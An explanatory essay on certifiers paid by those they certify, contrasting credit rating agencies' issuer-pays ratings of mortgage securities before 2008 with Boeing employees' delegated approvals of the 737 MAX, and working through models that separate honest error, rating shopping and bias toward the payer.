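# Certifiers paid by those they certify: credit ratings, Boeing's delegated approvals and AI evaluations

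## How rating agencies and Boeing employees came to certify their own paymasters

In certification, someone other than the seller vouches for a product that the buyer cannot easily check. Investors rely on certifiers because they cannot inspect the thousands of mortgages behind a bond, as do passengers, who cannot inspect a flight-control system. When the seller pays the certifier, the certifier has a conflict of interest, because it may have to reject the product of the company that pays it.

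Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies charged the issuers whose securities they rated, and they gave their highest grade to many mortgage securities that later defaulted. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. It is not obvious in either case whether the certifiers made honest mistakes or favored whoever paid them. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because AI developers now choose, pay or give access to many of the outsiders who test their models.

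### Ratings, tranches and the rules that made them necessary

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three large agencies alongside Moody's and Fitch, uses grades that run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to CCC and lower, with plus and minus signs for finer distinctions. Grades of BBB- and above are called investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk".

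When an agency rates an ordinary corporate bond, it grades a company's promise to pay, but in structured finance the seller builds the security that the agency will rate. A bank buys several thousand mortgages, pools them and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in slices, or tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool of $100 million has a junior tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If the loans lose $10 million, the junior investors lose everything and the middle investors lose a third of their money. The senior investors lose money only if losses exceed $20 million.

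That cushion lets an agency rate a claim on risky loans AAA. Sellers want it thin so that more of the deal can be rated AAA, because AAA securities sell for more and far more investors can buy them. In *Ratings Reform*, the legal scholar Coffee (2010) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study of subprime deals, which pool loans to borrowers with weak credit. Between 2001 and 2007, the AAA tranche made up an average of 82.4% of the securities in those deals.

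Banks then pooled the riskier tranches of many mortgage deals and sliced the new pool in the same way. The result was one kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security backed by a pool of other debts. Its senior tranche could again earn AAA if the agency forecast that the pooled tranches would not all fail together. A nationwide fall in house prices was the obvious way for that forecast to go wrong.

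Investors wanted ratings partly for the information and partly because the law required them. US banking and securities regulators used ratings to separate safe from speculative investments held by the institutions they supervised. One such rule, quoted by the economist White in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), barred state savings associations from acquiring or keeping corporate debt below investment grade. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required these ratings to come from firms it had designated as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a term it never formally defined. For three decades it turned most applicants away, apparently, as Coffee recounts, because it feared that newcomers would give generous ratings.

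Many large buyers therefore could not buy a bond without a rating from one of the designated agencies, whatever they thought of the bond. White (2010), in *Markets*, describes this as regulators outsourcing their judgments to the agencies. White argues that the policy virtually guaranteed that the agencies' mistakes would have serious consequences for the financial sector.

### From subscribers to issuers

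In the early twentieth century, Moody's earned nearly all its revenue by selling bond manuals to investors. In the early 1970s, the large rating agencies began to charge issuers, the sellers of the securities they rated, instead. S&P made the change in 1974. This arrangement is known as issuer-pays.

Smith and Walter (2001) explain in *Rating Agencies* that ratings are hard to sell to investors because an agency cannot stop people who have not paid from using a published rating, and even paying subscribers can pass it on. Issuers are easier to charge because a good rating lowers the interest they must offer or lets them sell to investors whose regulators or trustees require a minimum grade. Smaller agencies survived on subscriptions, mostly by running cheap quantitative models that needed no private information from the issuer. But for an agency that publishes its ratings, Smith and Walter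 saw no commercially feasible alternative to charging issuers.

The fees were small relative to the sums issuers raised. Smith and Walter report one estimate that, around 2000, S&P usually charged 0.0325% of a corporate issue's face amount, or about $97,500 on a $300 million bond. Moody's charged roughly 0.03% to 0.05%, with a minimum of $25,000 and a maximum of $80,000, and considerably more for complex issues. Structured finance already brought in a third of Moody's rating revenue in the first quarter of 2000.

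An agency whose fee is a percentage of the amount issued earns more from a larger deal. Moody's had a policy of charging in advance, which would have given it some protection on any single request. But an applicant who disliked the rating it was going to get could cancel the request, and Moody's would then not publish the rating. Applicants also practised rating shopping, asking several agencies for a rating and buying only the most favourable. A strict agency could lose the deal to a more lenient rival, and charging in advance would not stop the seller from taking its next deal elsewhere.

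Structured finance made this exposure worse. According to *The New Rules for Credit Rating Agencies*, a guide to the later reforms by the law firm WilmerHale, SEC economists noted that the arranger (usually the investment bank that puts the deal together) could adjust a transaction until it reached the desired rating and had a wide choice of agencies. An arranger can shift a few million dollars from the senior tranche to the middle one and ask again, whereas a car manufacturer cannot restructure its business to gain one grade.

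The clients had also become much larger. When the agencies mainly rated corporate bonds, Coffee notes, no single client accounted for even 1% of their business, because companies issued bonds only occasionally. Investment banks brought mortgage deals continually. In 2007 six underwriters controlled more than half of the market for mortgage-backed securities, and twelve controlled more than 80%. Lehman Brothers alone brought 120 offerings worth about $100 billion. A bank of that size could credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere, a threat the agencies had not faced before.

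Seven years before the crisis, Smith and Walter had already written that the conflict of interest was unavoidable. They argued that the agencies' concern for their reputations was the main thing keeping them from exploiting it. S&P and Moody's together held about 80% of the market, so the gain from shading one rating looked trivial beside the damage a scandal could do. Studies comparing the agencies' ratings also offered no clear evidence of exploitation. In the agencies' defence, White argues in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* that the issuer-pays arrangement ran for decades after the early 1970s before it failed.

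The objection is fair, and it rules out the simplest case against the agencies, that payment by the issuer is enough to corrupt a rating, but it does not clear them. Coffee observes that the failure was almost entirely in structured products and that corporate bond ratings had no similar problems. The corporate bond business had many small clients, who could not easily redesign their products. In the mortgage business, a dozen banks came to supply most of the deals, and the products were easy to redesign. The good record of the earlier decades is therefore weak evidence of how the agencies would behave when rating mortgage deals.

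### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

The loans had been getting worse for years. Between 2001 and 2006 the share of subprime loans with little or no documentation of the borrower's finances rose from 28.5% to 50.8%, and the share that were interest-only rose from zero to 22.8%, according to figures that Coffee reproduces. The agencies did not verify the loan data that arrangers sent them. House prices then fell, borrowers could no longer refinance, and in 2007 the agencies began downgrading on such a scale that the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing that September, *The Role and Impact of Credit Rating Agencies* (2007). By April 2008 S&P had downgraded 219 of the 400 subprime bonds in the main market index, seven of them from AA to CCC, as Lucas (2023) recounts in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*. Coffee cites an estimate that 36% of all CDOs built on US asset-backed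 securities had defaulted by July 2008. That same month, SEC examiners reported significant weaknesses in how the agencies had rated these products. The number and complexity of deals had risen substantially since 2002, and some agencies appeared to have struggled with the growth.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the applicable standards. An airworthiness certificate covers a single finished aircraft. It comes at the end of production and, according to the FAA (2026), confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. In principle, the manufacturer must show compliance, and the FAA decides whether the manufacturer has done so.

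Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification functions to qualified private individuals and organizations, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. The most detailed account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report is critical, but it acknowledges that the FAA has limited staff, that a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any outsider, and that aviation authorities elsewhere delegate too.

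The important change was in who picked the delegates. Under the older system, the FAA appointed "designated engineering representatives". Industry already paid these delegates, some as company employees and others as independent consultants. Each had a regular contact at the FAA who supervised the work.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took full effect in 2009. It lets a company designated by the FAA run a unit of its own employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Companies with enough experience, including Boeing, may appoint the unit's members with minimal FAA involvement. Boeing's appointees, known during the MAX programme as authorized representatives, made findings for the FAA but received their salary and benefits from Boeing and reported to Boeing supervisors.

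The new structure also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA, where they passed certification questions along. This was partly intentional, because FAA specialists had been fielding too many inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, later found that Boeing's procedural layers prevented the "free communication" of concerns to the FAA.

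Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees by the review panel's count, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. (The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees and 23 engineers.) The panel's figures work out to about 33 representatives per employee and more than 60 per engineer. Some of those engineers were new and had to do certification work of their own as well as oversight. The panel said the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

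The FAA also delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. Boeing had 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before final approval, according to inspector general figures cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA had designed the ODA programme to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep its own engineers on anything safety-critical or new. The committee and other investigators concluded that on the MAX the agency delegated work it should have kept.

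The FAA kept final approval of the design. On March 8, 2017, it granted the MAX an amended type certificate as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first approved in 1967. But Boeing's own unit could issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA withdrew that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It restored the power partially in September 2025 and fully, for both models, from July 20, 2026.

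### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs. A central cause of both crashes was MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading and overpower the aircraft's other flight controls when that sensor failed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. That may be correct, and the committee took it as a sign that the regulations were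 defective. If so, an authorized representative could have correctly found that an unsafe aircraft met the rules.

The two arrangements have a good deal in common, but a rating agency and a Boeing engineer stood in different places.

| | Rating agency before 2008 | Authorized representative at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm or employee | Outside firm | Employee of the manufacturer |
| Fee or salary | Fee from the issuer for each rating | Salary and benefits from Boeing |
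| Rivals | Two other large agencies and several small ones | None |
| Who appoints | The issuer or arranger, deal by deal | Boeing, with minimal FAA involvement |
| Who signs the final approval | The agency itself | The FAA for the design; Boeing's unit for finished aircraft, except where the FAA has withdrawn that power |

A rating agency that displeased a client risked losing revenue to a competitor. Boeing's authorized representatives had no competitors, but they could face pressure from their bosses, concern for their careers and colleagues who had a delivery schedule to meet. A regulator could also refuse the design, at least on paper, whereas nobody had to countersign a rating. Evidence about one kind of pressure does not necessarily apply to the other.

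### Honest error and bending to the payer

A bad certificate alone doesn't show whether the certifier made an honest error or bent to the payer. An error is honest if the certifier would have made it even if someone else had chosen and paid them. Certifiers bend to the payer when they would have judged differently or spoken up without the payer's influence, whether or not they noticed it.

Under the last part of that definition, a rating can count as bending even when the analyst is sincere, which some readers will find harsh. Suppose an analyst sincerely believes that house prices will not fall across the whole country at once, but that belief survived because a manager, worried about losing a client, sent every pessimistic forecast back for more work and let the optimistic ones through. The analyst has not lied, but the rating would have been lower if someone else had been paying, and the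 investor who bought the AAA tranche loses just as much as if the analyst had taken a bribe.

Errors should be classified by cause rather than by the certifier's sincerity, because the cause determines the remedy. If certifiers are influenced by whoever pays them, a different payer or a different way of choosing certifiers should improve their judgments, even if every one of them is honest. Threatening fines for dishonesty would achieve little with certifiers who believe what they sign. If their errors are honest mistakes unrelated to who pays, a new payer changes nothing, and the money is better spent on data, staff and methods. Sincerity is also very hard to observe from outside, while researchers can sometimes compare what certifiers do under different payers.

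The definition of bending includes silence because a certifier can mislead without signing anything false. House investigators found that some authorized representatives raised concerns about the MAX inside Boeing but did not report them to the FAA. No rule required them to. Their silence was bending if the same engineers would have reported the concerns had the FAA appointed and paid them.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either category, and Lucas gives the best example. New subprime issuance fell from $509 billion in 2006 to practically nothing after the end of 2007, so S&P had almost no fees to gain from generous ratings, but its ratings stayed too high. In April 2008 analysts at the bank UBS, including Lucas, expected 292 of the 400 index bonds to lose some principal, and more than 292 eventually defaulted. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 as investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. Lucas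 concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better, and that banning issuer-pays would not have made the ratings accurate.

This is strong but not conclusive evidence of honest error. S&P had its own earlier ratings to defend, and each downgrade meant admitting a mistake, although Lucas replies that by then its reputation gave it every reason to get the ratings right. Lucas's explanation for the incompetence raises a larger problem. Lucas thinks that because issuers paid for ratings and regulators required them, S&P could make money for decades without being good at credit analysis, and its skills declined. An analyst who could not do the job in 2008 would have got the ratings wrong whoever was paying, which is honest error on the definition above. But an agency that had depended on investors since the 1970s might have hired and trained better analysts. In that case, who paid did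 affect the 2008 ratings, through its effect on hiring and training over the preceding decades.

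## Theory: what honest error, shopping and bending would each look like

Honest error and bending to the payer can produce the same bad rating, but they should leave different patterns across many ratings, and economists have worked out some of those patterns. In the most innocent explanation, the agencies made an ordinary forecasting mistake and the structure of the products magnified it.

### Honest error in products that magnify it

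*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) begins with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the junior with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The senior tranche is therefore a tenth as likely to default as either bond, although the bonds themselves are no safer than before.

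To rate the senior tranche, an agency must estimate how often the bonds default together, which it never needed to know when it rated one company at a time. Call the correlation between the defaults r, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means the bonds always default together. The senior tranche fails with probability 0.01 + 0.09r, which is 5.5% at r = 0.5 and 10% at r = 1, the same as for a single bond. If r was really 0.5, an agency that assumed independence would estimate the senior risk at 1%, less than a fifth of the true figure, even if it had estimated each bond's default risk correctly.

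The senior tranche also magnifies mistakes about the bonds' own default risk. If defaults are independent and each bond has a 20% chance of default rather than the 10% the agency assumed, the senior tranche's risk quadruples from 1% to 4%.

Now suppose the bank combines the junior tranches from two such pools and slices them again to make a CDO. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail. If each bond has a 10% chance of default and defaults are independent, each junior tranche has a 19% chance of failing. The new senior tranche's risk is then 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, which is lower than that of the original bonds. With 20% bonds, the junior tranches' risk is 36% and the new senior tranche's is 13%. If a nationwide fall in house prices made the two junior tranches always fail together, the new senior tranche's risk with 10% bonds would be 19%, the same as theirs, and the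 second round of slicing would have given no protection.

Coval and colleagues also simulated something closer to a real deal, with 40 pools of 100 bonds and a 5% chance that any given bond would default within five years. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, qualified for the lowest investment grade. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and sliced again, and the middle tranche of this second pool qualified for AAA. When they raised the bonds' default probability to 7.5%, the bonds stayed in the BB range but that tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and fell below the rating scale, while the senior tranche of an original pool lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff. So if honest error explains the failures, they should be worst among securities that banks had sliced twice. These became common during the boom,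 as CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

The rating agencies applied the same few assumptions to thousands of deals. Their honest errors could therefore mostly run in one direction, whereas separate mistakes on each deal would be too harsh about as often as too generous. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove its subprime model. According to Coval and colleagues, Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and house prices that rose by a low or middling single-digit percentage, as they had for 50 years. Fitch's staff said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, and that the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. If the assumption about house prices was wrong, the ratings that depended on it would all be too high.

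Honest uncertainty can also push senior ratings upward. Suppose an agency thinks it equally likely that the two bonds are perfectly safe or that each has a 20% chance of default. Its best guess is 10%, which gives a senior risk of 1% in the formula. But the correct figure is the average of 0% and 4%, which is 2%. For the senior tranche of the CDO, the same correction raises the risk from 3.6% to about 6.5%. An agency that enters only its best guess will overrate these tranches on average, even if its guesses about the bonds are right on average. Coval and colleagues recommend building this uncertainty into the ratings, and acknowledge that agencies would then award far fewer AAAs.

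Coval and colleagues argue that the agencies did not appreciate how fragile their estimates were, and that neither did the regulators who tied bank capital to ratings or the investors who bought the securities. This is evidence of honest error, because issuers were not paying the regulators or the investors. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups largely relied on the agencies' judgment instead of their own and so were unlikely to catch the mistake. The agencies also had a reason not to look for it, since correcting it would have shrunk their most profitable business. Coval and colleagues accept that bad incentives also played some part.

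### Shopping among honest raters

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency reports what it believes. In their 2009 model, Skreta and Veldkamp assume that each agency makes an unbiased forecast and that the issuer can choose which forecasts investors see.

Shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest and unaware that the issuer approached a rival. Suppose each agency's error is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the errors are independent. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher rating, that rating will be too high by 0.56s on average. With three agencies, it will be too high by 0.85s. If s is two notches (a notch is one step, such as from A to A+), shopping adds about 1.1 notches with two agencies and 1.7 with three.

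An investor who understood this could subtract 0.56s from the rating and pay the right price, but would need to know how many agencies the issuer asked and how much they tend to disagree. Issuers had no reason to disclose either. Shopping therefore does the most harm to investors who take a rating at face value.

White defended issuer-pays on the grounds that it ran for decades before it failed. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that it failed when it did because assets had become more complex. On their account, issuers could have shopped all along, but when agencies rate a simple bond they nearly agree, so s is small and shopping gains the issuer almost nothing. When they rate a complicated CDO, they can honestly disagree by a lot, which makes shopping worthwhile.

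This explanation partly conflicts with the previous one, because shopping works only when agencies disagree, and they may all have made the same mistake about house prices. If the errors of two agencies have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from choosing between them falls by half, to 0.28s, and if the errors are identical, it is zero. Shopping therefore explains less of the overrating if more of it came from a shared mistake.

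An arranger could still shop for a rating with only one agency by redesigning the deal. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) includes a version of its model in which the agency sees the risk perfectly and reports it truthfully. After a bad rating, the issuer splits the security and adds just enough protection to the senior tranche to earn a good rating. The rating is accurate, but the tranche that investors buy carries the highest risk that still qualifies. If the agency's rating model has flaws, an arranger that tries many designs will tend to settle on one that the model overrates. Flaws that would average out over randomly chosen deals then produce ratings that are mostly too high.

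Shopping is hard to classify as either honest error or bending. The analyst's opinion is honest, because it would have been the same whoever paid. But investors receive a biased selection of opinions, because the issuer chooses which ones they see. The remedy is to publish every rating an issuer requests, or to let someone else pick the agency.

Over time, shopping may also change the agencies. Suppose one of two agencies sincerely uses a method that is more generous than its rival's by half of s. It will give the higher rating on about 64% of deals and win them. As it grows, the stricter agency must either keep shrinking or loosen its method to win the business back. Loosening for that reason is catering, which is a form of bending, even though the two methods first differed because of an honest disagreement.

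### When reputation is not worth protecting

Smith and Walter argued that the rating agencies could be trusted because an agency's reputation is worth more to it than any fee. Since this argument compares two amounts, economists can model it and check whether it holds.

In the main model of Bolton and colleagues, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only the bad ones can default. The rating agency posts a fee, then receives a private signal of the investment's quality that is right more often than not. It proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish. Since no issuer pays for a bad rating, the agency earns the fee only by proposing a good one.

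Some investors in the model are sophisticated and understand the agency's position. The rest are trusting and believe whatever rating they see. If the investment defaults, investors discover whether the agency misreported its signal. From then on they ignore an agency that lied, but they don't punish one that was honestly wrong.

An agency that has received a bad signal therefore compares two amounts. If it lies, it gains the fee, F. It also risks losing its future business, worth R, but only if the signal was right (probability q) and the bad investment then defaults (probability d). It inflates the rating whenever

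F > q × d × R.

Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time and future business is worth $10 million. The expected cost of a lie is then 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1.8 million, so the agency stays honest for any smaller fee. In a boom, bad investments may default only 5% of the time, because borrowers can refinance or sell at a profit. The expected cost falls to $450,000, so the same agency with the same reputation will lie for a $500,000 fee.

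Booms may also raise the fee, which depends on how many investors are trusting. In the model, trusting investors buy two units of an investment if it has a good rating, and every investor buys one unit if it has no rating. Suppose trusting investors make up a share t of the market and would pay G per unit with a good rating and N per unit with no rating. A lone agency that inflates its ratings can then charge up to 2tG − N per investor in the market. If G is $1 and N is $0.80, the agency can charge up to $0.20 when half the market is trusting and $0.80 when four-fifths is. If every investor were sophisticated, none would pay extra for a rating that the agency gave to everything, so inflation would earn nothing.

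"Trusting" investors are not necessarily foolish. Bolton and colleagues have in mind people such as pension fund managers, whose pay barely depends on how the bonds eventually perform. They note that rules restricting managers to highly rated securities could have the same effect.

The value of the future business at stake also varies. In a two-period version of the model, the agency always inflates ratings in the second period because it has no future business left to protect. By lying in the first period, it risks losing the chance to lie profitably in the second. It therefore tells the truth at first only if it values the second period's profit at more than 1/(q × d) times the first's. With the figures above, that is 5.6 times in normal conditions and 22 times in the boom. An agency that expects the boom to end soon has little reason to avoid inflating ratings.

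Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model a rating agency whose reputation depends on its conduct. They find that reputation disciplines the agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is too lax some of the time, and once it has built a good enough reputation through accurate ratings, it inflates ratings every time.

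Smith and Walter treated the reputations of S&P and Moody's as a safeguard, but in the model of Mathis and colleagues, a trusted agency can profit most from inflating its ratings. Moody's was also moving toward the wrong side of the model's income threshold before the crisis, though the available figures don't show whether it had crossed it. Structured finance, a third of Moody's rating revenue in early 2000, made up 44% of the company's total revenue by 2006, compared with 32% for corporate bonds, according to Coval and colleagues.

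Both models also depend on how well investors can detect a bad rating, and Bolton and colleagues admit that their assumption of perfect detection after a default is somewhat extreme. A rating is an estimate of probability, so a single default proves little. Langohr (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, points out that investors can measure a rating's accuracy only by following large samples over time. If an agency gives 20 tranches a grade that implies a 1% risk, but the true risk is 4%, there is still a 44% chance that none of them defaults, assuming they fail independently. Mortgage tranches do not fail independently, so there can be years without a default and then many at once, after the agency has collected its fees.

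Elamin, in *Believe Only What You See*, uses this difference to explain why the same agencies did well on ordinary bonds and badly on structured products. If nobody can ever verify a rating, Elamin finds no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows. If ratings are sometimes verified, however rarely, an agency that is patient enough will be fully honest. Agencies may not be that patient, because a manager may care mainly about this year's bonus even if shareholders care about the next 20 years. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation changes with the economy, through fees, default rates, expectations and the competition to hire analysts.

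Langohr, however, describes agencies as competing "for the market rather than in the market", meaning that they try to become the standard that investors use across a whole class of securities and avoid risking their reputation to win individual deals. This is plausible for corporate bonds but less so for mortgage securities, where clients are few and large. In Bolton and colleagues' model, too, an agency is more prone to inflate ratings for issuers that return often or bring large deals. A damaged reputation also doesn't always make an agency stricter. Baghai and Becker report in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that S&P eased its standards after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities, and that it then won back some of the business.

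More competition does not solve the problem in these models. A second agency weakens the temptation to inflate ratings, because an issuer will pay less for a second good rating than for the first, but it also leaves each agency with less future business to lose. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, two honest agencies serve investors worse than one honest agency, because the issuer can drop the worse rating and use the better one to sell to trusting investors. They still serve investors better than a single agency that inflates. Requiring every issuer to buy and publish both ratings gives the best result, because it removes both the reward for inflating and the chance to shop.

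New York's attorney general tried part of this in 2008, when the three large agencies agreed to charge issuers before the initial analysis. Bolton and colleagues find that an upfront fee removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but still lets the issuer keep a bad rating from being published. An agency that earns the same fee whatever it reports also has no reason to spend money on accuracy. If nobody supervises its methods, it will choose the cheapest one, which in the model is no better than a coin toss. Lucas blamed issuer-pays for a similar decline in skill, but here the decline follows from a reform meant to keep agencies honest, which can leave analysts sincere and unbiased but bad at their jobs.

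### The certifier on a salary

Boeing's authorized representatives earned no fees and had no rivals, so the models of rating agencies do not apply to them directly. But an employer can influence a certifier in other ways, and some of the models' calculations still apply.

An employer who appoints the certifiers can favour lenient ones without telling them what to decide. If engineers vary in strictness with standard deviation s, and a manager always picks the more lenient of two candidates, the people appointed will be 0.56s more lenient than the average engineer. This is rating shopping applied to people, but its effect lasts longer. An issuer has to shop again for each deal, whereas an appointment affects every finding the engineer later makes, even though each finding may be sincere.

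Promotion works more like the trade-off between fees and reputation. An engineer who holds up an approval may hurt their chances of promotion this year. One who approves a flawed design will probably never be penalized, because most flaws never cause an accident and many people share the blame for those that do. Suppose that objecting would cost the engineer the equivalent of a year's salary, and that the flaw has a 2% chance of causing an accident that investigators trace back to the engineer. A purely self-interested engineer would object only if such an accident would cost them more than 50 years' salary. Most engineers also care about the passengers, so the calculation exaggerates the danger that they will approve a flawed design, but it shows that fear of blame does little to deter them.

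Rating agencies also have salaried certifiers. An agency may weigh its fees against its reputation, but its analysts and compliance officers have their own jobs to consider. According to an account published by the Manhattan Institute, Scott McCleskey, who ran compliance at Moody's until September 2008, alleged that the firm "pushed out" its compliance chief as part of a campaign to keep ratings inflated. Moody's denied the allegation.

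Time pressure can bias a certifier even when nobody has selected or threatened them. An engineer with time for only six of ten planned tests may miss a defect but is unlikely to find one that is not there. An undetected defect counts as a pass when time runs out, so rushed certification errs towards approval. Afterwards, the result looks exactly like an honest oversight. But if the manufacturer cut the time to protect a delivery date, and the engineer would have found the defect in the time a regulator would have allowed, the approval was bent in the manufacturer's favour. If the regulator's own staff would have been just as rushed, it was an honest error.

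A company can also affect what reaches the regulator without changing the certifier's judgment. If a concern has to pass through three people, and each forwards four out of five, about half of all concerns reach the regulator (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). This can happen without anyone meaning to hide anything, and each person may believe they are sparing a busy agency a minor query. But if they work for the manufacturer, the concerns they judge to be minor will tend to include the expensive ones.

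A manufacturer has some stronger incentives to certify honestly than a rating agency does. Investors take the loss when a AAA bond fails, but a manufacturer whose aircraft crashes loses orders, pays compensation and may have to ground the fleet. Its senior managers therefore have strong reasons to want the truth from their own engineers. But they can act only on problems they hear about, and a middle manager judged on this quarter's deliveries may not report them.

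### Observations that would separate the explanations

| | Direction of errors | Link to money | If someone else chose and paid | Knowledge not passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model error | Mixed, unless certifiers share a mistake | None among equally difficult products | The same errors | None |
| Shopping among honest raters | Too high in published ratings, balanced across all ratings given | Grows with the number of agencies asked and their disagreement | Bias disappears | Lower ratings that the issuer never published |
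| Fees outweighing reputation | Too high | Larger for important clients and in booms | Bias shrinks | The agency's own lower estimate |
| Pressure on a salaried certifier | Towards approval | Follows deadlines and careers, not fees | Bias shrinks if the regulator appoints and protects the certifier | Concerns that stayed inside the company |

The direction of the errors is the easiest evidence to observe but the least informative, because all four explanations can produce ratings that are too high. Even honest error can do so if everyone trusts the same forecast of house prices. Errors in both directions would count against bending, but ratings that are uniformly too high would not prove it. A finer test is to examine the ratings that issuers rejected. If shopping were the only cause, an agency's rejected ratings would be too low on average by about as much as its published ones were too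 high. If the agency was inflating its ratings or had misjudged the housing market, the rejected ratings could be too high as well.

A link between errors and fees is better evidence, but complicated deals also pay more, so an honest agency that lacked the skill to rate them would also make its worst mistakes on its most lucrative work. Researchers therefore need to compare securities of similar difficulty whose clients were worth different amounts to the agency, or ratings of the same security by agencies with different amounts to gain. They can also look at timing, because inflation driven by fees should fade when the fees disappear, while errors from a bad model should continue. Lucas's evidence from 2008 relies on this reasoning.

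The most direct test is to change only who pays. Researchers have come close to this with statistical comparisons of real ratings and with experiments on auditors. But the test can mislead, because a new payer may also want generous ratings. For example, a fund manager who can buy only investment-grade bonds might favor generous ratings to get a higher return. The test can also miss slow effects. If issuer-pays weakened the agencies' skills over 30 years, as Lucas suggests, switching the payer for six months would change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that payment had never mattered.

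Records of what certifiers knew are the most direct evidence of motive. An analyst who privately expects a security to fail and rates it AAA has not made an honest error about its risk, though the record must still show that the client influenced the rating. One worried email is weaker evidence, since someone in any large organization will have doubted the plan, and the people who decided the rating may have sincerely disagreed. The absence of such records does not clear anyone, because an analyst who came to believe what the client needed to hear would have written nothing incriminating, and neither would an engineer who was chosen for being easygoing. For salaried certifiers, the most useful comparison is between what they told their colleagues and what they told the regulator about the same problem.

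## Internal records of the rating agencies

After the downgrades, investigators obtained the agencies' internal email, which is the best evidence of what analysts believed when they assigned the ratings. SEC staff were the first to examine whether Fitch, Moody's and S&P had followed their published methods and managed their conflicts of interest, as The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008) explains. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, used Moody's as its case study in a 2011 report. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (April 2011). Many of the original messages are in the exhibits from the subcommittee's hearing a year earlier, also titled *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). The Justice Department began its own investigation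 in November 2009, according to then Attorney General Eric Holder, and sued S&P in 2013.

Several of these investigations found that agencies were overworked. According to *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, a trade press report, SEC staff concluded that two agencies had not hired enough people to keep up with CDO deals, and that two had issued some ratings while questions about the deals were still open. Seven lawyers in Moody's CDO group handled 40 to 60 deals in 1999, while about 12 lawyers handled more than 600 in 2006, or roughly 50 each. The crisis commission calculated that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day that year, and later downgraded 83% of them.

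Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told senators that the agency had open positions but could not fill them fast enough, and agreed that it was profitable at the time. Rushed analysts make mistakes no matter who pays them, so overwork alone is weak evidence that issuers' payments influenced ratings. Records that give someone's reason for a particular choice are more useful.

### Famous messages and their context

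The subcommittee's staff conducted more than 100 interviews and depositions, collected millions of pages of documents and presented about 100 numbered exhibits at the hearing. Messages selected from so many documents can prove that something happened but are weak evidence of how often it did.

The best-known exchange, reproduced in Naked Capitalism (2008), took place at S&P on April 5, 2007. One analyst called a mortgage deal "ridiculous", and a colleague agreed that the model missed half the risk. When the first said that S&P should not be rating it, the colleague replied that S&P rated every deal, even one "structured by cows". The two distrusted the model and thought S&P almost never refused work. But neither mentioned a client, a fee or an instruction from a manager, so the exchange is poor evidence of why S&P rated the deal.

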